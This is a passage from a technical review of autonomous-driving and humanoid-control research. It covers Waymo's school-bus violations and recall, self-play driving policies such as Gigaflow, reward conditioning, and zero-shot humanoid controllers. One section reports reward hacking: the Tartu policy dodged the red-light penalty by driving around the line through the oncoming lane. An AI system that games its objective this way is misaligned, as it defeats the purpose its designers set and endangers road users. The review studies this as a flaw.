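Nobody was hurt. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were not Waymo's, which supports the company's point about human drivers. Those drivers' actions would also have been bad training examples for any system that learns from recordings of traffic.

The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, but the sequence suggests a different fault from the one in the recall, since the car's query concerned the bus's signals, not whether it was in the way. If so, the November update could have worked as intended and still not prevented this violation. The NTSB is also investigating an incident two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route, and another on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin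 school bus* (2026).

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall had worked. Most of the incidents the agency identified took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

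Both statements can be true. Most of the post-fix incidents may have happened in the first few months, before a later release solved the problem. But schools were closed for part of the time since March, and a citation requires someone to record the violation and the police to act on it. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is not public. Without that total and the number of school bus encounters, outsiders cannot tell how much the cars have improved.

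### What the car has to recognise

As a line of code, the rule would look roughly like this:

if *school bus* and *signals active* and *law applies on this road*, then stay at zero speed.

A programmer could write that rule in a minute. TrafficSignBench gave its planners the identity of the sign they were facing, but a car on a real street has to work out for itself whether each condition is true.

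Recognising a school bus with active signals is mostly a task for learned perception. The lights flash, so a single camera frame may show a lamp unlit, and the lights vary between makes of bus. The stop arm is visible only from some directions. In the Atlanta incident the car approached from the right and the arm was on the left, so the bus probably hid it. In January Waymo said it had worked with the Austin district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests the company was still working on recognition after the fix, though it doesn't show that poor recognition caused the violations.

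Written definitions can help by stating what the perception system should look for. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a list of questions to Waymo, counts passing a bus as a possible violation when the bus is preparing to load or unload, doing so, or just finishing, and whenever the arm is out. Engineers could also write a cautious default that treats every stopped school bus as active until the car has good evidence that the signals are off. The car would then sometimes wait behind a parked, empty bus, and the default would not help if the car mistook the school bus for another vehicle.

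### Staying stopped

After a car decides to stop for a school bus, it must keep deciding correctly to stay stopped. Suppose the bus loads for 30 seconds and the car checks the bus's signals ten times a second, with a 0.1 per cent chance of missing them at each check. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss in the 300 checks is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 per cent, so a car that drove off at the first miss would pass about one bus in four.

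A written rule can almost eliminate this problem by making the car remember its earlier checks. Once it has stopped, it moves only after the signals have appeared off for, say, two seconds, or 20 checks in a row, so isolated misses have no effect. A van that blocks the view for five seconds could still cause the car to move too early, so the rule also needs to treat signals the car can no longer see as still active. The police-officer recall involved a similar difficulty.

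These numbers are only an illustration, and nobody has reported that Waymo's cars failed in this way. The fault Waymo did report was in its cars' priorities. The car had a reason to stay and a reason to move, and a wrong prediction about the bus or another priority vehicle made it move. Engineers can settle such a conflict in advance by specifying that an active school bus takes precedence, which is a constraint in the sense used in the opening section. The remedy Waymo describes gives the bus the same precedence, although the recall report does not say whether engineers wrote this as a rule or trained the system to follow it.

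The report also does not specify whether the prediction method was a learned model, though Waymo's general design suggests it was. Either way, a change to how the cars predicted other road users caused them to break a traffic law that had not changed. The report does not mention Waymo's validation layer either, so it is unclear why that layer's check against traffic law did not keep the cars stopped.

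The reported defect cannot explain all the violations before the fix. Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with the August release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and that the first known case was on 22 September. Atlanta's count starts in May, so the earlier violations must have had one or more other causes. Waymo also linked 12 citations to the defect, while Austin alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November. The NTSB has given an account of one morning after the fix, but there is no general public explanation for the violations since then. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the regulator as saying it aims to identify the causes of those later reports.

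### Exceptions and advice

States differ on whether drivers must stop for a bus on a four-lane road or across a median. Written rules can cover most of these differences, because statutes already list the exceptions and medians rarely change. Waymo could store each state's law in a table and mark divided roads on its map. A car that moved from Texas to Georgia would then need a new table entry rather than retraining, though it would still have to detect when road works had changed the layout. East Oltorf Street has five lanes, including one for left turns, but no median, and the NTSB treats passing the bus there as a violation of Texas law.

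When the car is unsure, a person can help, but only if the answer is reliable. Suppose the car asks for advice when it puts the chance of active signals at 60 per cent, and that agents are right 98 per cent of the time. After a "no", the chance that the signals are active anyway is

(0.6 × 0.02) / (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.98) ≈ 0.03.

The car would pass an active bus about once in every 34 times it received this answer. Asking a second agent would cut the risk to about one in 1,600 if the two made independent mistakes, but two people looking at the same poor image may well make the same mistake. A written rule could forbid the car to move on an agent's advice while its own sensors detect an extended arm. That rule would have helped on 12 January only if the sensors had detected the arm, and the NTSB has not published what the car or the agent could see. NHTSA has asked Waymo what criteria the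 car and its remote agents use to decide when the car may proceed.

Waymo could have carried out the suspension that Austin asked for using only a clock, without its cars having to recognize buses. The district's hours added up to more than eight every school day. A ban would almost certainly have prevented violations in those hours, but it would also have stopped every ride then, including the many that would never have met a school bus. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety specialist Philip Koopman asks how a company should decide whether to keep operating when it has proof that its cars are breaking traffic law, and points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in them.

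## Driving learned by self-play, with adjustable objectives

Waymo's school bus fault came from two conflicting priorities, staying stopped and clearing the road, and its engineers had to decide which should take precedence. Engineers can instead give every priority a number, train the policy under many combinations of these numbers, and pick a combination afterwards. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) took this approach at Apple in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, using a simulator called Gigaflow. Their policy learned without any recordings of human driving, by practising in simulated traffic where every other road user was a copy of itself. This technique, called self-play, had earlier produced expert programs for Go and StarCraft.

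### Traffic made of copies

Gigaflow runs 38,400 small worlds at once on eight graphics processors. Training repeats these steps:

1. The simulator takes one of eight synthetic town maps, stretched, skewed or mirrored, and places up to 150 road users on it at random. Each gets a size, from a pedestrian's footprint to a vehicle 7 m long, and a destination with up to three waypoints on the way.
2. Each road user observes the nearby lanes, road edges and traffic lights, and the position, size and speed of the 20 nearest others. It does not observe where they are going.
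3. One network chooses an action for all of them, every 0.3 s of simulated time. An action is one of 12 combinations of changes in forward and sideways acceleration.
4. The simulator moves everyone and gives each road user a reward.
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely. The software first discards about 80 per cent of the steps, such as driving straight along a quiet road, because their results were almost exactly as expected and would teach the network little.

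A full training run simulates 1.6 billion km of driving, or about 9,500 years, in under ten days. The computing costs less than $5 per million km, or under $8,000 in total. The simulated distance is more than three times the real-road distance covered by Waymo's crash data.

Self-play supplies the examples of recovering from mistakes that behaviour cloning lacks, because agents constantly leave their lanes and crash early in training. Skills then appear in stages. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes to merge into one. After a billion steps of training, the agents avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through. After 100 billion steps, all of them merged reliably, although nobody had written a rule for taking turns.

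The researchers did script some bad driving. Up to 5 per cent of agents occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake hard at arbitrary moments. The software excludes these agents' own experience from training, so the policy learns to cope with such drivers without learning to drive like them.

### One network, many objectives

The reward is a weighted sum,

*r*(*s*, *a*) = *w*₁*r*₁(*s*, *a*) + *w*₂*r*₂(*s*, *a*) + …,

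where each *r*ₖ scores one aspect of driving and each weight *w*ₖ sets how much it matters. These are the main terms:

| Term | Contribution to the reward | Range of *w* |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | +1 for reaching a waypoint or the destination | fixed |
| Collision | −(*w* + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −*w* | 0 to 3 |
| Comfort | −*w* at each step for every limit on acceleration or jerk that the agent exceeds | 0 to 0.1 |
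| Red light | −*w* for crossing the stop line | 0 to 1 |
| Lane keeping | small rewards and penalties for position and direction in the lane | several ranges |
| Progress | a small reward for moving along the lane faster than 2.5 m/s | fixed |

The policy is trained with reward conditioning: at the start of each episode, the simulator draws new reward weights for every agent and gives them to the network as inputs. The policy is written π(*a* | *s*, *w*), where the weights *w* replace the goal *g* from the opening section. The same network learns to run red lights when doing so increases its reward, if the red-light weight is low, and to wait if the weight is high.

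Changing the red-light weight, *w*, can change the best action in the same scene. In a simplified case with two reward terms, a car stands at a red light with its destination just beyond it. Running the light earns 1 − *w* immediately. Waiting earns the full 1, but later, and Gigaflow discounts rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step. If the light stays red for 10 s, or about 33 steps, waiting is worth 0.999³³ ≈ 0.97. The car should therefore wait if *w* is above roughly 0.03 and run the light if *w* is lower.

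If the light stays red for a minute, waiting is worth only 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82, and the threshold rises to 0.18. Nearly a fifth of the agents would then do better by running the light. The researchers noticed this effect and capped red lights at 10 s during training. They report that the policy still waits at the much longer lights in some benchmarks, because it reacts to the current scene and training never gave it a reason to stop waiting.

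Random weights also make the traffic more varied. Some copies drive cautiously, others run red lights, and a few drive against the flow. An agent observes its own weights but not those of other agents, so it has to allow for the possibility that nearby agents may be reckless.

To see how the weights affect driving after training, the researchers tested 200 random settings on scenes from nuPlan, the simulator used in the planner comparisons above. A policy with a low weight for staying aligned with the lane made a U-turn to reach a goal behind it. One with a low comfort weight took sharper turns to stay in its lane. These changes required no retraining, so they are a case of transfer between objectives.

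### Scores on three benchmarks

The team tested a single policy zero-shot on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, a simulator built on scenes that Waymo's cars recorded. All scores are out of 100.

| Test | Gigaflow | Best earlier system | Type of earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, official test routes | 93 | 90 | Hand-designed |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 92 | Hand-designed |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 | Hand-designed |
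| nuPlan Val14, reactive traffic | 93.8 | 92.2 | Learned, with search |
| Waymax | 99.2 | at most 94.3 | Behaviour cloning |

On Waymax, the Gigaflow policy collided in 0.43 per cent of scenarios, compared with 4.59 per cent for the cloned policy. The team reviewed all 187 of the Gigaflow policy's collisions and judged only five avoidable. Most of the others happened because a simulated car swerved into the policy's car or because the scenario began with a collision. Waymax has no overall score, so the team created its own formula, but the lower collision rate does not depend on it.

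The CARLA results are weaker evidence of situation transfer than the nuPlan and Waymax results, because Gigaflow's eight training maps are variants of CARLA's own towns. nuPlan and Waymax use real streets the policy had never encountered. Some nuPlan scenes come from Singapore, where traffic keeps left, and the mirrored training maps probably helped there. However, Gigaflow's lead on nuPlan is small, and nuPlan does not penalise running red lights.

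The test scenes begin with real traffic, but variants of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the car-following formula described earlier, then control the other cars. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe this as driving among human drivers, which is an overstatement, although in Waymax the other cars do follow the paths that human drivers took.

In simulated traffic made up only of Gigaflow agents with cautious weights, the agents averaged 3 million km between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The comparison is weak evidence of safety on real roads, however, because the simulated drivers have nearly perfect perception and share the road only with cautious copies of themselves. The team acknowledges that it worked entirely in simulation and largely left perception out.

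### The traffic rules that emerged in Tartu

A group at the University of Tartu in Estonia wants to put a self-play policy into a real car. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) used the open simulator PufferDrive to train two policies on a detailed map of their city, with 436 km of lanes and a reward modelled on Gigaflow's. Each network had about 600,000 parameters, a tenth of Gigaflow's, and trained on far less experience. The Transformer, which performed better on Waymax, had 57 years of driving, and the other policy had 630.

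The Transformer scored 96.4 on Waymax, not far below Gigaflow, but only 17 to 29 on the three CARLA tests, where Gigaflow scored 92 to 99. It covered 67 to 84 per cent of the route on average in CARLA, which multiplies route completion by a penalty for violations. Its low scores came largely from breaking traffic laws, taking wrong turns and getting stuck. It did not crash much more often than Gigaflow.

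Some of the red-light violations came from a flaw in the reward. The training simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, and penalises a car for touching it. The policy learned to avoid the penalty by moving into the oncoming lane and driving around the end of the line into the junction. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the written objective while defeating its purpose. It accounted for 16 per cent of the 110 violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected. Most of the rest probably came from a difference in definitions, because the car had already crossed the line when the light changed and CARLA counted that as a violation. Gigaflow had very few violations with what seems to be a similar reward, and the Tartu group cannot explain why.

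The researchers set no penalty for running stop signs. Their map does not distinguish stop lines from yield lines, and yield signs are much more common in Tartu, so they did not want the car to halt at every line. The policy learned to stop for traffic rather than for the sign. In 62 per cent of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched, the car had no other vehicle to give way to. In 14 per cent of cases, its failure to stop created a dangerous situation. It is unclear whether Gigaflow's agents had a stop-sign penalty, because that paper's main text mentions one but its detailed list of rewards covers only red lights.

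Sisask and colleagues then built scenes in Tartu to find out which rules the Transformer had picked up without a specific reward:

- It turned from the correct lane in 127 of 128 scenes, though before left turns it often changed lanes only one to three seconds ahead.
- Two copies approaching a junction from different roads never collided in 63 scenes. But the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of them, although it had priority. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the cars, the outcome changed in only one scene.
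- It stopped for 39 per cent of pedestrians waiting at a crossing. When a pedestrian was already walking across, it usually drove behind them, but in 15 per cent of scenes it cut across in front.

The rules that emerged were the ones that helped a car reach its goal without a collision. Turning from the wrong lane risks a collision, which is reason enough to learn to use the correct lane. But two copies of the policy can avoid each other equally well whichever goes first, so the reward doesn't favour the car on the main road. Drivers in real traffic need to agree on who goes first, and the law already specifies this.

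Penalising a car for entering the junction on red, whichever lane it uses, should close the loophole at the lights. Giving way is harder to score, because a car may slow down for other reasons or may not need to slow at all. The group has not found a general way for a program to determine whether a car yielded at a line, so this objective is as hard to write down as the behaviour.

Reward conditioning did work in Tartu, where adjusting the weights changed the driving in the intended direction even though the policy was far from roadworthy. Nearly half of all collisions involved at least one driver with a collision weight below 0.1, although only about 19 per cent of random pairs would include such a driver (1 − 0.9² = 0.19). Drivers with a preference for one side of the lane also kept to that side.

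### Driving among strangers

A driving policy that trains only with copies of itself may learn to rely on their habits. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested this with BehaviorBench, a benchmark that puts the same planner among different kinds of traffic. They trained a self-play policy on fixed-weight rewards for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It caused almost no collisions among its copies, but about ten times as many among cars that followed the IDM formula. That higher rate did not fall steadily even as training reached 100 billion steps, and a more elaborate reward widened the gap between the two kinds of traffic.

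On 1,000 scenes chosen for heavy interaction, the policy scored 59.5 among copies of itself, 48.5 among cars controlled by a model that imitates people, and 46.7 among IDM cars. It scored 38.8 among cars that replayed human drives, which cannot react to other cars. PDM-Closed, the strong rule-based planner from the earlier comparisons, scored only 24.0 among IDM cars because it cannot change lanes and often fails to reach its goal. Self-play had therefore taught the policy useful skill at negotiating with other cars, and some of that skill transferred to cars that were not its copies.

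In routine driving, PDM-Closed did better than the self-play policy. It scored 92.1 on nuPlan's standard test and the self-play policy scored 67.2, partly because the policy's reward did not include comfort. Distelzweig and colleagues combined the two planners, using the self-play policy only when all 15 of PDM-Closed's proposals failed. The combination scored 92.5 on nuPlan and 48.5 among IDM cars in the interactive scenes, slightly better than either planner alone.

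Distelzweig and colleagues think that reward conditioning, as in Gigaflow, can narrow the gap between how well a policy drives among copies of itself and how well it drives among strangers, because it exposes the policy to more varied drivers. But they point out that it requires enormous amounts of training, and that engineers have to choose a range for each reward weight instead of tuning a single set of weights.

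Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, found that conditioning a policy on adjustable weights can lower its driving skill. They trained a small imitation of Gigaflow with three such weights, for goals, collisions and leaving the road. It scored 94.7 on held-out Waymo scenes, compared with 99.3 for an otherwise similar policy with fixed weights, and 91.8 compared with 98.0 when they moved the policies to nuPlan. They call this loss a "diversity tax" and attribute it to one network having to represent incompatible objectives.

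These scores are hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. The score is supposed to count drives that reach the goal without a collision, yet on nuPlan the fixed-weight policy scored 98.0 with a collision rate of 9.6 per cent. The separate goal and collision rates on the Waymo scenes still support the main finding, because the conditioned policy reached fewer goals than the fixed-weight policy (96.6 against 99.6 per cent) and had more collisions (4.6 against 1.9 per cent).

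The performance lost by making objectives adjustable may shrink with more training. Marvi and colleagues trained for 1.5 billion steps, while Gigaflow trained for a trillion. Gigaflow's agents still could not merge reliably after a billion steps, so Marvi and colleagues may have tested the conditioned policy at an early stage of training. Their result still suggests that a developer with a modest budget should not expect to get adjustable objectives without losing some performance.

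Marvi and colleagues also produced varied traffic without varying the driving objective. In each episode, half of the agents earn an extra reward for making their three nearest neighbours less certain about what to do, and the others learn to drive among them. The resulting policy scored 99.4 on the Waymo scenes, just above the fixed-weight policy, and 99.1 on nuPlan. But its only setting switches between normal driving and provoking other drivers, so users cannot request a smoother ride.

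### Keeping self-play close to human driving

Copies of a policy trained by self-play can settle on conventions that people do not share. If two cars meet in a narrow street, both can pull to the left or both to the right, and either works as long as they agree. A policy that has settled on the left would collide with a human who pulls to the right. In a real example, the Tartu policy habitually gives way on the main road, which causes no trouble among copies but would confuse a human driver behind it.

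Gigaflow's driving resembles human driving to some extent. On a benchmark that compares simulated traffic with recordings, it scored 0.62, while the recorded drivers scored 0.72 and the best models trained on human data scored about 0.66. But a policy that keeps every car stationary scored 0.50, so policies with similar middling scores can drive very differently. Gigaflow's pedestrians move by the same steering equations as its cars. Like Gigaflow, *SHRED* (2026) uses no demonstrations, but it gives vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians their own rewards, goals and ways of moving.

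Other researchers add some human data to self-play. The general idea is to maximise *J*(π) − λ*D*, where *J*(π) is the expected return, *D* measures how far the policy's actions depart from those of a model of human drivers, and λ sets how heavily that departure is penalised. At λ = 0 this is pure self-play, and at a very high λ it is close to imitation. In between, the policy can learn recoveries that people seldom need while still following human conventions in ordinary traffic.

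*SPACeR* (2025) uses a large model trained on human driving as the reference, and adds a reward for behaving as that model predicts. An earlier method, Human-Regularized PPO, relied on a small set of demonstrations. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) continues in this direction. Sisask and colleagues cite it as a possible way to teach a policy to yield without writing a formula for yielding. As with behaviour cloning, the policy may pick up human faults unless another reward term prevents it.

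### From object lists to camera images

All these policies receive the positions of other road users as numbers. Training one directly on camera images would mean rendering a realistic picture at every step, which is far too slow for a billion kilometres of driving. In *TerraTransfer*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) at Applied Intuition, an autonomous-vehicle software company, avoid this by teaching a policy to drive before teaching it to interpret camera images.

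The first stage trains a policy by self-play in the company's own simulator, TerraZero. Training covers more than 2.4 billion km in 96 hours on 16 processors, and reward weights vary between agents, as in Gigaflow. One part of the network summarises the road, another summarises other road users, and a third turns these summaries into a probability for each action.

In the second stage, they freeze this network and use it as a teacher. They replace the two summarising parts with a vision model that has to produce equivalent summaries from a camera image. Training uses 1.83 million frames for which they have both the image and the positions of everything in the scene. The teacher receives the positions, the student receives the image, and two measures of error bring the student into line:

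- The first compares their action probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives braking a probability of 0.9 and continuing 0.1, while the student gives 0.6 and 0.4. The error is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23, and it falls to zero when the probabilities match.
- The second compares how the two networks group scenes. If the teacher's summaries of two junctions are similar, the student's should be too. The comparison uses only the few directions in which the teacher's summaries vary most, since the remaining variation is mostly noise.

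Xiong and colleagues argue that detecting every car and lane in the image and passing the list to the teacher, a more obvious design, would solve a harder problem than necessary, because many different lists lead to the same summary and the policy uses only the summary. The drawback of their design is that it would not produce the kind of object list that Look used to separate UniAD's perception errors from its planning errors.

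The student trains in ten hours on eight processors. On 88 scenarios in HUGSIM, the simulator that renders camera views from recorded drives, its HD-Score is higher than those of published end-to-end models and close to its teacher's. This also tests situation transfer, because the training frames come from nuPlan and the test scenes from nuScenes, another collection of recordings. The researchers changed how the simulator measures comfort and time to collision because their policy outputs one action at a time instead of a planned path, so the student's scores are not directly comparable with those in Look's experiment.

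DriveZero also trains a planner without human trajectories and then transfers it to camera input. Its HD-Score of 42.6 is well above UniAD's, even allowing for differences between simulator versions. Together, the two systems make it plausible that a camera-based policy can learn without copying human actions. But they do not remove the need for recordings, since TerraTransfer still requires real images with accurate labels. If those images come mostly from careful human driving, few will show the view from a car halfway off the road.

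### How far the objective can move

In the opening section, a taxi's best turn depended on whether its passenger was carsick or late for a train. For the carsick passenger, engineers can raise the comfort weight in Gigaflow's policy. The policy has no separate setting for urgency, because the rewards for progress and for reaching the goal are the same for every agent. Engineers could still make it drive faster by raising the permitted top speed, which is also an input, or by lowering the weights on comfort and red lights, which would make it more likely to give a rough ride or break the law.

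The names of the settings can also be misleading. Distelzweig and colleagues made aggressive, normal and cautious drivers from a single conditioned policy, and tested each among IDM cars. The aggressive driver reached its goal most often and collided most, as intended. But the cautious driver collided slightly more than the normal one, apparently because hesitating in dense traffic is also dangerous. An engineer who changes a weight therefore still has to test how this affects the driving.

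No weight in the reward acts as a hard constraint. The highest red-light penalty in Gigaflow is 1, the same as the reward for reaching one waypoint. If an agent had four such rewards just beyond a red light, running it would yield more discounted reward than waiting once the wait exceeded about 86 s, because discounting would then reduce the value of those rewards by 4 × (1 − 0.999²⁸⁸) ≈ 1. The trained policy may wait anyway, since no light in training stayed red for that long. Its waiting would then depend on the training conditions and not on the objective its designers wrote. A developer who wants a car never to run a red light would need a separate check, like the validation layer in Waymo's cars.

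Raising the penalty to 100 after training would not solve this. The network was trained only on weights between 0 and 1, and these experiments do not show how it would respond to a value so far outside that range. Engineers also cannot add a missing reward term without retraining. To make the policy stop for school buses, they would have to put buses with flashing lights into the simulator, write a penalty for passing them, check that no car can avoid the penalty by taking a detour, and train again. Some researchers who build humanoid controllers have tried to avoid this retraining with policies that accept rewards written after training.

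## Humanoid controllers that accept new objectives without retraining

Lifting a plate shifts a humanoid robot's balance, and taking a step changes what its hands can reach. Engineers have usually dealt with this by writing separate controllers for walking and for handling objects, with more code to switch between them as the robot walks, stops, stabilises, reaches, grasps and walks again. In January 2026 the robot maker Figure announced Helix 02, control software for its humanoids. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, one neural network with 10 million parameters replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. As with Tesla's 300,000 lines, the line count alone is not evidence that the network does the job better.

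### Training a robot to follow human movement

Helix 02 has three layers. System 2 interprets the scene and the instructions. System 1 turns camera images, touch and joint readings into target positions for every joint, 200 times a second. System 0, the network that replaced the C++ code, sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second so that the robot follows those targets without falling over.

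Figure trained System 0 on more than 1,000 hours of human movement. Behaviour cloning would not work on such data, because a motion recording shows where a person's limbs went but not which motor commands would move a robot's limbs the same way. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, a paper on another humanoid controller, point to the same lack of recorded commands. Engineers therefore use reinforcement learning to find the commands. The usual procedure is as follows:

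1. Software converts each recording from the human body to the robot's joints.
2. A simulator runs many copies of the robot at once, more than 200,000 in Figure's case, and each copy tries to follow part of a recording.
3. A reward measures how closely it succeeds. A common form is *r* = exp(−*k* Σ(*q*ⱼ − *q̂*ⱼ)²), where *q*ⱼ is the angle of joint *j*, *q̂*ⱼ is its angle in the recording, and *k* sets how strict the comparison is. With *k* = 2, a robot with ten joints each 0.1 radians off (about 6°) earns 0.82 out of 1. If they are 0.5 radians off, it earns less than 0.01.
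4. When training ends, the engineers load the network into the real robot.

A simulator never matches the real robot exactly. If every simulated floor has the same friction, the policy may come to depend on that value and slip on a real kitchen floor. Engineers therefore randomise the physics, a technique called domain randomisation. In the notation of the opening section, they maximise the average of *J*(π) over many slightly different worlds *P*, in the hope that the real world falls within the range. Li and colleagues varied the mass of each body part by up to 5 per cent and shifted the torso's centre of mass by up to 2 cm. They also varied the friction, added noise to the sensor readings, and gave the robot random pushes of up to 0.5 m/s.

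Figure did not publish its ranges, its reward terms, any success rates, or a comparison with the old code. Its main evidence is a video in which a robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher, taking 61 actions in four minutes without human help. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that nobody outside the company knows how many attempts this took or how the robot would cope with a different kitchen, and that the dishes were plastic. The video also tests all three layers together, so it provides little evidence about System 0 alone.

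System 0 can do a new task only if System 1 supplies the movement of each joint. People often know what they want a robot to achieve but not how its joints should move, and a reward function can express that goal directly. Other researchers have built humanoid controllers that accept a reward function written after training. The mathematics behind these controllers was first used for much simpler tasks.

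### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, studied objective transfer, where only the reward changes. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features,

*r* = *w*₁φ₁ + *w*₂φ₂ + …,

where each feature φ measures something about the current step. Gigaflow's reward has the same form. For a given policy, let ψ₁ be the expected discounted total of φ₁ from now on, ψ₂ the total of φ₂, and so on. These totals are the policy's successor features. Adding up weighted rewards gives the same result as weighting the added-up features, so the policy's value is

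*w*₁ψ₁ + *w*₂ψ₂ + ….

The totals depend on the policy and the world but not on the weights, so once an agent has learned the totals, it can evaluate the policy under any new weights with a few multiplications.

Suppose φ₁ counts metres walked forwards and φ₂ counts seconds with both arms raised. Policy A has totals (4, 1) and policy B has totals (1, 3).

| Weights | Objective | Value of A | Value of B | Better policy |
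|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Walk forwards | 4 | 1 | A |
| (0, 1) | Raise the arms | 1 | 3 | B |
| (1, −2) | Walk with the arms down | 4 − 2 = 2 | 1 − 6 = −5 | A |

The agent can choose A for the last objective even if it never trained on that objective, but A is only the better of the two. A policy that walked 4 m without ever raising its arms would score 4.

The agent can also combine its stored policies. At each step it calculates the value of taking each available action and then following A or B, and takes the action with the highest value, so it may act like A at one moment and like B at another. Barreto and colleagues proved that the combined policy does at least as well as the best stored one. If the estimated values are off by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε for a discount factor γ of 0.98.

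The method has trouble when the new reward is not a weighted sum of the features. Suppose the robot earns one point for every second in which it walks and raises its arms at the same time. Policy B raises its arms for three seconds and walks one metre, but its totals (1, 3) are the same whether or not it does both at once, and no choice of weights can express that condition. A reward for picking up a box would fit the method even less well, because neither feature measures anything about boxes.

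Barreto and colleagues point out that the assumption excludes no reward in principle, because a designer can always include the reward itself as a feature, though this requires knowing the reward before training. A follow-up paper, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018), shows that some performance guarantees are possible even for rewards that the features cannot express.

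### Learning the features as well

If every possible state of the world were its own feature, any reward that depends on the state would be a weighted sum of features. The totals would then be the expected discounted number of visits to each state, which researchers call the successor measure, *M*. The value of a policy would be the sum of *M*(*s′*) × *r*(*s′*) over all states *s′*. A humanoid has far too many states to list, so Touati and Ollivier proposed in 2021 to compress this enormous table into two learned functions, the forward-backward representation:

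*M*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) ≈ *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*) · *B*(*s′*) ρ(*s′*).

*F* and *B* each output a list of *d* numbers, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The forward function *F* summarises where the robot will go if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows policy π_z. The backward function *B* summarises a state as one the robot might reach. ρ(*s′*) is how common state *s′* is in the training data. The task vector *z*, also a list of *d* numbers, specifies the policy's objective.

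Substituting the approximation into the formula for value gives *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*) · *z*, provided that *z* is the average of *r*(*s*)*B*(*s*) over the training data. A person can therefore give the robot a new reward in three steps:

1. Take a sample of stored states *s*₁, …, *s*_N and calculate the new reward for each.
2. Compute the task vector *z* = (1/*N*) Σ *r*(*s*ᵢ)*B*(*s*ᵢ).
3. Run the policy π_z(*s*), which chooses the action *a* with the largest *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*) · *z*.

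For a toy example with *d* = 2, let the sample contain one standing, one crouching and one lying state, for which *B* outputs (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). A reward of 1 for standing and 0 otherwise gives *z* = (0.67, 0). If *F* is (3, 1) for straightening the legs and (1, 3) for bending them, the two actions are worth 2 and 0.67, so the robot straightens its legs. A reward for lying down gives *z* = (0, 0.67), and the robot bends them. (In a real system *F* also changes with *z*.)

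The same vector can represent other kinds of task. To make the robot take up a pose *g*, the user sets *z* = *B*(*g*). To make it follow a recorded movement, the software keeps updating *z* from the next few frames.

Training needs no reward for any particular task. The software draws many task vectors, runs the corresponding policies, and adjusts *F* and *B* until their predictions are consistent from one step to the next, meaning that the visits expected from now on equal the next state plus γ times the visits expected from there. It also trains a policy network to output good actions directly, because the robot has no time to compare every possible action. As in Gigaflow's reward conditioning, the policy receives its objective as an input, but here training produces the features. Researchers call this approach zero-shot reinforcement learning and call the resulting controllers behavioural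 foundation models.

### Meta Motivo

In theory, forward-backward training finds the best policy for every reward if *d* is unlimited and the data cover every state, but in practice the policies tend to collapse into a few that are of little use. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) addressed this by steering training towards human movement. Their model, Meta Motivo, controls a simulated human body with 23 movable parts.

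Training used 8,902 motion recordings, about 29 hours in total, excluding those that involved objects. During training, a second network learns to distinguish the states that the policy reaches from those in the recordings. The policy receives extra reward for states that this network classifies as coming from the recordings. The comparison depends on the task vector, so when the vector represents a walk, the policy's movement has to resemble a recorded walk, not just any human movement.

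The researchers then gave the model 45 reward functions, 50 poses and 990 recordings it had not trained on. For comparison, they trained a separate policy for each reward, pose and recording.

| Test | Trained separately for each task | Meta Motivo, 25 million parameters | Meta Motivo, 288 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return on rewards | 250 | 152 | 180 |
| Poses reached | 98% | 48% | 66% |
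| New recordings followed | 94% | 83% | 84% |

The smaller model reached 61 per cent of the specialists' performance on rewards and 73 per cent across all tests. It needed about 12 seconds to process a new reward and carry out a ten-second task. A planner that used the simulator itself to look ahead scored 18 per cent higher on rewards but took at least half an hour per task.

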